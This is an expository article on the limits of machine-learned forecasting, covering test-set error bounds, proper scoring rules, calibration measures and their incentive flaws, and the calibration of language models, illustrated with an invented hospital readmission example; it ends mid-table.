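# How far learned models can predict people and systems: calibration, distribution shift and rare events

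## How a learned model turns past cases into forecasts, and how forecasts are scored

A learned predictor is a computer model that makes forecasts from patterns fitted to past cases rather than from handwritten rules. A model fitted to hospital records can forecast which patients will soon be readmitted, and one fitted to weather observations can forecast tomorrow's temperature. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, list child protective services, criminal justice, education and medicine among the high-stakes fields that use such models. How much trust a forecast deserves depends on how analysts built the model and how well its earlier forecasts scored. The following example, an invented hospital, illustrates both steps.

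### Fitting a rule to records

Suppose the hospital is about to discharge 1,000 patients and wants to know which will come back within 30 days. It has records on 5,000 earlier patients. Each record lists some features, such as age, diagnosis and the number of admissions in the past year, and an outcome, which is 1 if the patient came back within 30 days and 0 if not. Of these earlier patients, 5% came back. This is the base rate, the frequency of the event in the whole group.

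A learning procedure starts with a large set of candidate rules for predicting an outcome from features, tries them on the records and keeps one that does well. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck. A rule's performance is measured by a loss, a number that shows how bad each mistake is. The simplest is zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate. But false alarms and missed events are rarely equally bad. Seldin's example is a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. At those prices, it is worth calling whenever the chance of fire is above roughly 1 in 1,500, whereas an alarm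 designed to minimize the error rate would ring only when the chance was above one half.

A rule's success on the records it learned from is a poor guide to its success on new patients. A rule that copies the outcome of the most similar patient on file makes no mistakes on the records themselves, because everyone on file is their own closest match. This is called overfitting, which means that the rule reproduces accidents of the records that will not recur. In Seldin's extreme case, an analyst tries to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The candidate rules include every possible table of IDs and answers, and the sample covers at most half of the students. One of these tables must fit the sample perfectly, but it has only a 50% chance of being right about each of the other students. Its expected error over the whole student body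 is therefore at least 25%, compared with zero on the sample.

The standard remedy is to leave some records out of the fitting. The hospital fits its model on 4,000 patients, the training set, and measures the error on the remaining 1,000, the test set. As Seldin points out, records are not a test set just because they are called one. If an analyst tries ten models on the test set and keeps the best, the test set has been used to select the model, and the winner's score will on average be too good. Cantrell and colleagues, who fitted up to 15,160 models for each outcome they studied, therefore used separate data for training, for picking the winner and for scoring it. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows how reuse goes wrong with an example in which an analyst generates many random rules, keeps those that happen to beat 50% on the test set, and takes their majority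 vote. The vote beats chance on that test set even though every rule guesses at random.

### What the same-distribution assumption buys

A model's test error is a guide to its error on the next 1,000 patients only if those patients resemble the test patients. Statisticians usually assume that all patients, old and new, are drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution over features and outcomes. Such draws are called independent and identically distributed, or "i.i.d." They are also exchangeable, which means that shuffling past and new patients together doesn't change their joint probabilities, so any future patient could just as easily have been in the test set. If the model was fixed before the test, its expected test error therefore equals its true error, which is the average error over the whole population the patients come from.

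*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives sufficient conditions for this step from test to population: the test data must be independent of the model, they must be i.i.d. draws, and there must be enough of them. According to the paper, nobody can test the i.i.d. condition directly, and it serves more as a guide to collecting data. As an example of what can go wrong, Seldin describes a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. A hospital that changes its discharge policy after the test has the same problem.

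Even when the assumption holds, a test set can flatter a model by luck. For one fixed model and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits how much, whatever the distribution happens to be. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ test cases,

$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{test error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose the model was wrong about 50 of the 1,000 test patients. With $\delta = 0.05$ the added term is $\sqrt{2.996/2000} \approx 0.039$, so the hospital can state with 95% confidence that the true error is below 8.9%. The 95% means that at most 5% of the test sets the hospital might have drawn would understate this model's true error by more than 3.9 percentage points. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many patients.

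The bound can also account for choosing among several models. If the hospital picks the best of $M$ candidates on the test set, $\ln(1/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(M/\delta)$. The margin grows from 3.9 to 6.2 points for 100 candidates and to 7.9 for 15,160, a surprisingly small increase for so many models. The birthday example has so many candidate tables that the margin exceeds 80 points, which makes the bound useless, as it should be. The formula for a single fixed model does not apply to training error. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) uses it in simulations with the caveat that it is no automatic guarantee if the same sample was used both to fit the model and to score it.

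Hoeffding's margin is also much wider than necessary when mistakes are rare. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) calls it "extremely loose" when the true probability is close to 0 or 1. An exact binomial calculation for the same 50 mistakes in 1,000 gives an upper limit of about 6.3%, compared with Hoeffding's 8.9%.

Either way, the limit applies to the average error across patients. If 40 of the 1,000 test patients were on dialysis and the model was wrong about every one of them, they would add only four percentage points to the error rate, and the guarantee would still hold. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case, not on average.

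### Chance, ignorance and irreducible error

More records and better fitting can reduce the hospital's error only up to a point. The conditional probability of the outcome given the features, $q(x) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$, is the share of all patients with features $x$ who come back. A rule built on the exact $q(x)$ for every $x$ makes the best possible use of the features, and the error it still makes is the irreducible error.

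Suppose the only feature is whether the patient had another admission in the past year. Of the 1,000 patients, 200 did, and 30 of these will return (15%). Of the other 800, 20 will return (2.5%). Both rates are under half, so the best yes-or-no forecast is "no" for everyone. It is wrong for the 50 patients who return, and no learning method can make fewer errors with this feature alone.

Now a pharmacist finds that 40 of the 200 had stopped taking their medicines before this stay. Of these 40, 24 will return, against 6 of the remaining 160. The best rule predicts that the 40 will return and that no one else will, and it is wrong 16 + 6 + 20 = 42 times. The irreducible error has dropped from 5.0% to 4.2%, though nothing about the patients has changed.

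Error is therefore irreducible only with respect to a given set of features. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) accordingly states every limit relative to a declared set of information. In *The role of the information set for forecasting*, Holzmann and Eulert (2014) proved for a wide family of scores that a forecaster who makes ideal use of a larger body of information never scores worse on average, and scores the same only if the extra information leaves the forecasts unchanged.

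The theorem holds only on average, so a new feature can make a particular case *more* uncertain. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of a property whose chance of sale looks close to zero until one learns that it is a Park Avenue penthouse, which moves the chance towards 50%. Likewise, the risk for the 40 patients off their medicines went from 15% to 60%. The theorem also assumes that features are used ideally, which a model fitted to limited data does not achieve. Cantrell and colleagues removed features that were almost always absent, because these produced spurious correlations and made the forecasts worse.

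Uncertainty that remains because of chance once the features are known is called aleatoric, and uncertainty from the forecaster's ignorance is called epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may put 50% on each answer in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word. In the hospital example, ignorance arises when every candidate rule is too simple to match $q(x)$, or when 4,000 records are too few to find the best candidate. *Position* (2025) documents a dispute over whether error from an overly simple family of models counts as irreducible. It does not if irreducible error means the error that remains after the best possible use of the features.

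*JUCAL* states the common rule of thumb that more cases reduce ignorance and more features per case reduce chance. So low scores alone do not show that an outcome is inherently unpredictable, as Freiesleben and Zezulka insist, because unmeasured features or too little data could produce the same scores.

More data from the same source does not always reduce ignorance. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows this with a small example, adapted here to the hospital. A new implant either always leads to a readmission or never does, with even odds, and no patient on file has the implant. The uncertainty is plainly ignorance and not chance, since one patient with the implant would resolve it, but the odds would stay the same however many records of patients without the implant were added. Young also shows that disagreement among several separately trained networks,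 a popular measure of ignorance, can shrink to zero while ignorance of this kind remains as large as ever.

### Scoring probabilities

A yes-or-no answer hides most of what the hospital could use. Patients at 15% and at 2.5% both get a "no", although a nurse with time for 200 phone calls would want to tell them apart. So the model should output a probability $p$ for each patient, and the hospital needs a way to score probabilities against outcomes $y$ that are only ever 0 or 1. Two scores dominate, and for both of them lower is better:

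$$\text{Brier score} = (p-y)^2, \qquad \text{logarithmic score} = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if } y=1 \\ -\ln(1-p) & \text{if } y=0 \end{cases}$$

Each score is then averaged over the patients. If the forecast is 15%, a patient who comes back adds 0.72 to the Brier total and 1.90 to the logarithmic total, while a patient who stays away adds 0.02 and 0.16.

The squares and logarithms look arbitrary next to the plain gap between $p$ and $y$, but the plain gap rewards dishonesty. A doctor who believes a patient's risk is 15% has an expected gap of 0.255 if she reports 15% and only 0.15 if she reports zero. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the meteorologist Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play, in 1950. Such a score is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster does best on it, in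 expectation, by reporting the probability she believes. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. Let $q$ be the probability that $Y=1$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\big[(p-Y)^2\big] &= q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 \\
&= p^2 - 2pq + q \\
&= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).
\end{aligned}$$

The forecaster controls only $(p-q)^2$, which is zero when $p=q$ and positive otherwise. The logarithmic score is strictly proper too.

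The remaining term, $q(1-q)$, is the same irreducible error in Brier units, and it is why a perfect model does not score zero. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) simulated 1,000 patients with risks spread evenly between 0 and 1 and gave each a forecast equal to their true risk. The typical score was 0.167. A score of zero on real patients would more likely come from a mistake in the analysis than from a perfect model. The paper also compares two changes of 10 percentage points. Forecasting 20% for a patient whose risk is 10% raises the expected score by 0.01. If the patient's true risk is 20% instead of 10%, the expected score rises by 0.07 even when the forecast is perfect. Brier scores from two hospitals with different patients are therefore not comparable. A low score also does not establish that a model is calibrated, meaning that events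 given probability $p$ happen in a share $p$ of cases.

All strictly proper scores rank the perfect forecast first, but they can differ on which of two flawed forecasters is better, even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel stress. Suppose an event has a true probability of 5%, and one forecaster says 0.1% while another says 12%. The Brier score ranks the 0.1% forecast higher because it is closer to 5%. The logarithmic score ranks the 12% forecast higher, by a wide margin, because it heavily penalises a forecast near zero when the event happens, and the penalty is infinite if the forecast was exactly zero.

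Evaluators now apply the same formulas to AI systems that forecast world events. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) ranks language models by Brier score. *Foresight Arena* (2026) contrasts the Brier score with trading profit, which an agent can raise by betting heavily on near-certain events even if its other forecasts are poor.

### Accuracy without skill

A score on its own is hard to read, so analysts compare it with the score of some simple reference forecast. R-squared does this for squared error. In the version that Cantrell and colleagues use, the reference forecast for every case is the average outcome in the training data, $\bar{y}_{\text{train}}$:

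$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - p_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y}_{\text{train}})^2}.$$

A value of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no improvement on the average. Negative values are possible, because the model has to face cases outside its training data. With a yes-or-no outcome the training average is just the base rate, and $R^2$ is one minus the ratio of two Brier scores. For the hospital's 1,000 patients the numbers come out like this, counting a forecast above 50% as a "yes":

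| Forecast | Accuracy | Brier score | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for everyone | 95.0% | 0.0500 | −0.05 |
| Base rate, 5% for everyone | 95.0% | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Exact risk given earlier admissions | 95.0% | 0.0450 | 0.05 |
| Exact risk given earlier admissions and medicines | 95.8% | 0.0349 | 0.27 |

A rule that answers "no" for every patient is 95% accurate. It makes the same 50 mistakes, so the Hoeffding calculation above would give it the same guarantee. The forecast in the third row has the same accuracy, but it would help that nurse a good deal. The third row also shows that a good model can have a low $R^2$. The forecasts in that row are the best anyone could make from earlier admissions, yet they improve on the base rate by only 5%.

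A model's skill is its improvement over a reference forecast. The idea comes from meteorology, where the reference is often persistence (tomorrow will be like today) or climatology (tomorrow will match the historical average for the date). Cantrell and colleagues define skill as the model's $R^2$ minus the $R^2$ of a simple benchmark. They use a regression on the single feature most strongly related to the outcome. In the hospital example, the forecast using both features has a skill of 0.21 over the one using only earlier admissions.

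How much a model appears to improve on a benchmark depends heavily on the benchmark. Cantrell and colleagues predicted the measured height of 15-year-olds from data collected up to age nine. Their best procedure reached an $R^2$ of 0.62, against 0.33 for a simple regression that used only the child's sex. This was one of the largest gains among the 484 outcomes they studied, but the simple regression also reached 0.62 when they added the child's height percentile at age nine.

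## Calibration and what it leaves out

Three of the four forecasts that the hospital compared are calibrated, although their scores do not show it. Of the patients with a forecast of 5%, 5% came back. The forecasts of 15% and 2.5% based on earlier admissions match the outcomes in the same way, as do the forecasts that also use the pharmacist's information. The $R^2$ of these three calibrated forecasts ranges from 0 to 0.27.

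Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the exact definition. A predictor $p$ is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $v$ that it outputs,

$$P(Y=1 \mid p(X)=v) = v.$$

Calibration concerns the average outcome over all cases given the forecast $v$, whatever their features. Two calibrated forecasters can therefore give tomorrow different chances of rain, such as 60% and 30%, because they group tomorrow with different days. A model can also overestimate risk for one group of patients and underestimate it for another, and these errors can cancel out among patients given the same forecast.

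### Reliability diagrams and the choice of bins

With real records nobody knows the probability on the left-hand side, so analysts estimate it. They sort the cases into bins by forecast and plot the share of events in each bin against the bin's average forecast. This plot is a reliability diagram. A calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal, and points below it mean that the forecasts were too high. Suppose the hospital tests a new model on the same 1,000 patients, and the model uses only four forecast values:

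| Forecast | Patients | Came back | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 15 | 3% | 2 points |
| 5% | 300 | 9 | 3% | 2 points |
| 12% | 100 | 8 | 8% | 4 points |
| 18% | 100 | 18 | 18% | 0 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap across all cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \bar{y}_m - \bar{p}_m\rvert.$$

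Here $n_m$ of the $N$ cases fall in bin $m$, $\bar{y}_m$ is the share of those cases in which the event occurred, and $\bar{p}_m$ is their average forecast. With one bin per forecast value, the result for the hospital is $0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.04 + 0 = 0.020$.

Many analysts use ten bins of equal width instead. Patients with forecasts of 1% and 5% then share a bin, with an average forecast of 2.5% and an observed return rate of 3%. Patients with forecasts of 12% and 18% share another, with an average forecast of 15% and an observed return rate of 13%. The ECE falls to $0.8 \times 0.005 + 0.2 \times 0.02 = 0.008$, even though the patients and forecasts are the same. With a single bin it is zero, because the average forecast and the overall return rate are both 5%.

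Wide bins hide errors when overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel out. Narrow bins hold only a few patients each, so the observed share can differ from the true probability by chance, which looks like a calibration error. In the extreme case, each bin holds one patient, every observed share is 0% or 100%, and even a model that forecasts the true probabilities can get a large ECE.

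Gopalan and Hu show how abrupt the jumps can be. Their example has two equally common kinds of case, one in which the event never happens and one in which it always does. A forecast of 50% for both is perfectly calibrated. If the forecasts change to 49.9% and 50.1% respectively, the ECE rises from 0 to 0.499. Using an even number of equal-width bins also gives 0.499, because a bin boundary at 50% separates the two forecasts. With a small odd number of bins, both forecasts fall in the middle bin and the result is 0.

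The problem also arises with real models. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, compared many saved versions of an image classifier. When they increased the number of bins from 5 to 2,000, the relation between calibration error and predictive quality reversed. An ECE therefore means little unless the binning rule is reported with it.

Smooth calibration error avoids bins. It is the largest value of $\mathbb{E}[w(p)(Y-p)]$ over all weighting functions $w$ that stay between −1 and 1 and have a slope of at most 1. Such a function can change by at most 0.002 between 49.9% and 50.1%, so the smooth error in the two-case example is about 0.0005.

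### Calibration plus refinement

The Brier score splits exactly into a part for calibration and a part for everything else. Take all cases with the same forecast $p$, and let $\bar{y}_p$ be the share of them in which the event happened. The algebra that proves the Brier score proper works here too, with $\bar{y}_p$ in place of the true probability: the average of $(p-y)^2$ in this group is $(p-\bar{y}_p)^2 + \bar{y}_p(1-\bar{y}_p)$. Averaging over the groups gives

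$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_p \frac{n_p}{N}(p-\bar{y}_p)^2}_{\text{calibration score}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_p \frac{n_p}{N}\,\bar{y}_p(1-\bar{y}_p)}_{\text{refinement score}}.$$

Lower is better for both the calibration score and the refinement score. The refinement score is small when each group contains mostly events or mostly non-events. It depends only on how the forecaster sorts the cases into groups, so changing the forecast for a whole group from 12% to 8% leaves it unchanged.

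The hospital's new model has a Brier score of 0.0459, of which 0.0005 comes from miscalibration and 0.0454 from the remaining error. Forecasting the base rate for every patient is perfectly calibrated but has a worse score of 0.0475. The new model does better despite its slight miscalibration because it distinguishes patients with different levels of risk.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, make the same point with a place where it rains every other day:

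| Forecast | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on wet days, 0% on dry days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% on wet days, 25% on dry days | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

If it rains on half of all days, a test of calibration alone would pass a forecaster who always says 50%. It would fail one who says 75% before every rainy day and 25% before every dry day, although anyone who recorded those forecasts and the outcomes could convert them into perfect forecasts. Foster and Hart equate expertise with this ability to sort days by outcome. In a climate where rain usually lasts exactly two days, a forecaster who recognises the first day of a wet spell can group together days that are followed by rain 90% of the time. The variance of outcomes within that group is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip.

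The scores from this split are informative only if there are far fewer distinct forecasts than cases. If a forecaster never repeats a number, every group holds a single day and the refinement score is zero.

### How to be calibrated without knowing anything

Anyone who knows the base rate can be calibrated by forecasting it every time. The task seems harder when a forecaster must announce a probability each morning for weather that may follow no fixed distribution. In 1985 Oakes and Dawid showed that no deterministic method can guarantee calibration in that setting. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) sets out the argument, in which an adversary computes each day's forecast in advance and makes it rain exactly when that forecast is below 50%. Every forecast is then at least 50 points off.

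Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can get arbitrarily close to calibration in the long run by randomizing, even if an adversary chooses the weather to prevent it. The forecaster draws each forecast from a probability distribution, and the adversary may know the distribution but not the draw.

One proof treats the problem as a game between the forecaster and an adversary. If the adversary had to reveal tomorrow's probability of rain first, the forecaster could copy it and would have no error on average. According to von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of moves doesn't matter in such a game when both sides may randomise. So a good randomised forecast also exists when the forecaster moves first.

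There are also explicit recipes for making calibrated forecasts that require no knowledge of meteorology. Suppose the forecaster uses only the values 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. Past days with a 40% forecast included three more rainy days than that number implies, and past days with a 50% forecast included three too few. For tomorrow, the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50%. Rain would increase the error at 40% and reduce the error at 50%, and a dry day would do the reverse, so the two effects nearly cancel in expectation whatever the weather. Unless some forecast value already has no error, a suitable pair of neighbouring values always exists, because 0% can only be too low and 100% only too high.

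V'yugin cites a result of Kakade and Foster that slightly rounding a deterministic forecast at random is enough for calibration. He also proved that if the possible forecasts are at least $\Delta$ apart, an adversary can keep the average error at $\Delta/4$ or more, which is 2.5 percentage points for forecasts in steps of ten. Calibration can also take a long time to achieve. Gopalan and Hu report that the classic method's total error over $T$ days grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, so the error per day shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$, and halving it takes eight times as many days.

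A long calibrated record doesn't prove that a forecaster knows the subject, because a procedure that requires no such knowledge can also produce one. Foster and Hart conclude that a test of experts should use the Brier score, which measures refinement as well as calibration.

### Why calibration is still worth having

People can take a calibrated forecast at face value without knowing how it was made, which is useful even when the forecast is poor. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true probability of rain would carry the umbrella whenever it was at least 10%. The same threshold is also the best way to use a forecast that is merely calibrated. Gopalan and Hu prove that treating a calibrated forecast as the true probability is the best way to use it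 in every decision problem, and that only calibrated forecasts have this property.

The hospital's new model is miscalibrated. If a phone call is worth making only above a risk of 10%, the staff will call the 100 patients with a forecast of 12%, even though their actual rate is 8% and the calls aren't worth making. For a decision whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Gopalan and Hu show that the loss from trusting the forecasts is at most twice the ECE. Here that limit is 0.04, if the gaps in the table are the true ones.

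The comparison is only with other uses of the same forecast. If the forecast for every patient is the base rate of 5%, the hospital's best response is to call nobody. It will miss all 50 returning patients, but no other way of using that forecast would do better on average.

### Removing the calibration error as forecasts arrive

Calibration depends on the probabilities a forecaster states, and refinement depends on how the forecaster sorts days into groups, so it should be possible to correct the probabilities and keep the expertise in the sorting. Replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency lowers the Brier score by exactly the calibration score. For example, if it rained on 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, each 70% becomes 40%. This correction is easy in hindsight, but the forecaster can't make it in advance because the observed frequencies aren't known until the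 record is complete.

Foster and Hart proved that forecasts can be corrected day by day by replacing each one with the frequency of rain on the *previous* days that had the same forecast. They call this "calibeating" because the corrected forecasts beat the originals by the amount of the calibration error. In the place with alternating rain, every past day with a forecast of 75% was wet and every past day with a forecast of 25% was dry, so from the third day on, the corrected forecasts are 100% and 0%.

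The method pays a small price for using past averages instead of final ones. The $i$-th time a forecast value comes up, the running average adds an extra squared error of at most $1/i$, and these extras add up to no more than $1+\ln t$ over $t$ days. With $k$ distinct forecast values, the corrected Brier score therefore satisfies

$$\text{corrected Brier} \;\le\; \text{original refinement score} + k\,\frac{1+\ln t}{t}.$$

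This guarantee holds for any weather and any forecasts, even if an adversary chooses both. For eleven forecast values, its last term is 0.087 after 1,000 days and 0.011 after 10,000. The guarantee is therefore of little use when the record is short or the forecaster's calibration score is already small, though the correction may do better in practice than in the worst case.

The corrected forecasts need not be calibrated. Foster and Hart also give a randomised procedure that both corrects forecasts and produces calibrated ones, but its guarantee improves more slowly. *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a calibrated procedure for yes-or-no events that corrects as fast as the simple one, up to a constant factor. It also extends the idea from the Brier score to proper scoring rules in general. Its method runs a separate learning algorithm for each forecast value,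 so the days with "70%" form one problem and the days with "80%" another.

### Measures that reward misreporting

A calibration measure is called truthful if, as with proper scoring rules, a forecaster minimises its expected value by reporting the true probabilities. Expected calibration error (ECE) is far from truthful. In an example from *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025), each case has its own true probability between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports these exactly never repeats a number, so ECE compares each forecast with a single outcome and is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always says 50% gets an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the number of cases grows.

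Binning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Lu and colleagues calculate that with $n$ cases in $m$ bins, chance alone gives the honest forecaster an error of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, while the constant forecast, which uses only one bin, has an error of order $\sqrt{1/n}$. Hartline and colleagues found a related flaw in every calibration measure known before theirs. Replacing all forecasts with their average never raises the measured error, whatever the outcomes.

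Their remedy is the averaged two-bin error. It splits the forecasts at a threshold $c$, squares the total error on each side, and averages over all thresholds between 0 and 1:

$$\text{ATB} = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\frac{1}{n^2}\left(\Big(\sum_{i:\,p_i<c}(p_i-y_i)\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_{i:\,p_i\ge c}(p_i-y_i)\Big)^2\right)\right].$$

To see why this is truthful, let $q_i$ be the true probability in case $i$, and suppose the outcomes are independent. For any bin $S$,

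$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{i\in S}(p_i-y_i)\Big)^2\Big] = \Big(\sum_{i\in S}(p_i-q_i)\Big)^2 + \sum_{i\in S}q_i(1-q_i).$$

The first term is zero for an honest forecaster. The second is noise, and its total over both bins is the same wherever the threshold falls, so no choice of forecasts can reduce it. The usual binned error, even in its squared form, divides by the number of cases in each bin, so a forecaster can reduce the noise by putting cases into fewer bins.

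The Brier score is also truthful, but it does not measure calibration, because a calibrated forecaster still scores above zero unless the outcomes are certain. ATB tends to zero if and only if the forecaster is calibrated. When Lu and colleagues extended the approach to problems with more than two possible outcomes, their rankings of image classifiers also became much less sensitive to the number of bins.

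ATB is truthful for a batch, where the forecaster submits all forecasts before seeing any outcome. In a sequence, a forecaster can use later forecasts to offset calibration error caused by earlier bad luck. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with three blocks of days. Suppose each block has 100 days. Each day in the first block has a 50% chance of rain, every day in the second is certain to be dry, and every day in the third is certain to be wet. Suppose it rains on 54 of the first 100 days. An honest forecaster says 50%, then 0%, then 100%, and gets an ECE of 0.013. A dishonest forecaster does the same but also says 50% on eight of the dry days in the second block. It then rained on 54 of the 108 days given a 50% forecast, so the ECE is zero.

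In August 2026 Gokul and colleagues proved that any measure for sequences that tends to zero for calibrated forecasters and stays above zero for miscalibrated ones will sometimes reward a false report. This happens because honest forecasts can look badly calibrated after a very unlikely run of outcomes. Suppose each of $n$ days has a 50% chance of rain but all of them happen to be dry, and then rain is certain on each of the next $n$ days. An honest forecaster says 50% and then 100%, so it rained on none of the days given a 50% chance. A forecaster who says 50% throughout looks perfectly calibrated, because it rained on half of all the days.

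Such a run has probability $2^{-n}$, so the gain from lying can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues construct measures under which honesty is optimal up to a factor that approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the sequence grows. The impossibility therefore matters mainly in principle, but the incentive problem with ECE is large enough to affect ordinary comparisons of models.

### Why training often produces calibration

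Most modern networks learn by minimising a proper loss, usually the logarithmic score, and many end up calibrated without being trained specifically for calibration. If a model's 70% forecasts come true 60% of the time, changing them to 60% would lower the loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model is close to calibrated exactly when no gentle adjustment of its outputs would lower its loss by much. The paper's explanation is that a deep network can make such an adjustment with a few extra layers, so good training should already have found the improvement.

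A simpler model, such as logistic regression, may be unable to relabel its outputs. Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve to the features. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, cases without the event are spread evenly from −3 to 1 on a scale, and cases with the event from −1 to 3. The true probability is 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. The S-curve with the lowest loss is miscalibrated because it slopes through the middle region, where the true probability is flat.

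The argument also requires a low loss on new cases. Błasiok and colleagues use this requirement to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers, which fitted small datasets perfectly, was badly calibrated. Language models learn from so much text that their loss on new text is nearly the same as their training loss.

A language model's loss, though, is computed on the next word or word fragment, while users care about the answer. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The proposed explanation is again relabelling,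 and it assumes that the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. A model often can't do this when it reasons at length before answering, and calibration failed in that setting.

### What later training does to language models

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through further training on instructions and human preferences. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the effect of this training in six open models on multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, using the probability each model assigned to each option. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. ECE rose only from 0.057 to 0.080 in the largest Llama model, but from 0.062 to 0.384 in the smallest Gemma model.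 Putting the questions in chat format raised ECE by another 2.7 points on average.

They also asked the model how confident it was in the same answer, presented either as its own or as the user's. Its confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as its own, depending on how they asked. Presenting the answer as the user's is therefore a partial remedy that needs no retraining.

Models are overconfident partly because developers reward guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a blind guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers often uses the same all-or-nothing reward. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), Ma, Wen and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics, and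 its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

Whether such training worsens calibration depends on the measure. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks in Ma and colleagues' study, the ECE of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372, because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already too high. But stated confidence became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one dropped from 0.61 to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

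### Temperature scaling, probes and calibration rewards

The cheapest repair leaves the model alone and relabels its outputs. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each forecast by a constant $\tau$, which the analyst fits by minimising the logarithmic score on held-out cases:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A $\tau$ above 1 pulls every forecast towards 50%. The order of the forecasts stays the same, so temperature scaling cannot make a model better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

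Adjusting a single constant, as temperature scaling does, may also not be enough. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model trained to forecast world events. Answers it gave with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and answers it gave with 75% confidence were right only 44% of the time. A temperature of about 3 would correct the 93% figure, but it would lower the 75% figure only to 59%, and no temperature can bring it below 50%. Platt scaling, an older method that can shift the log-odds up or down as well as rescale them, could correct both.

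Sarfati and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the network's internal activations whether an answer is right. It ranked answers no better than stated confidence did, but it was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. On questions from a different news source, the probe's ECE rose to 0.140, still below the 0.178 for stated confidence. Ma and colleagues had little success with a similar classifier, which reduced the ECE on one set of competition problems only from 0.370 to 0.363. Their classifier used statistics of the generated text, which may hold less information than the activations.

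Developers can instead build calibration into the reward. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model that states confidence $p$ receives $2p-p^2$ for a correct answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. This equals 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the Brier score. If an answer has a 30% chance of being correct, stating 30% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.09, while stating 100% gives −0.40. After this training, the model more often stated low confidence when it was wrong, and its accuracy did not fall.

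Ma and colleagues did see a loss with a reward of this type. They argue that in an overconfident model, training for accuracy pushes confidence up while training for calibration pushes it down, so the two interfere. Their own method rewards the reasoning and the confidence statement separately. The averages over the five mathematics benchmarks, all for stated confidence, were:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE |
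|---|---|---|
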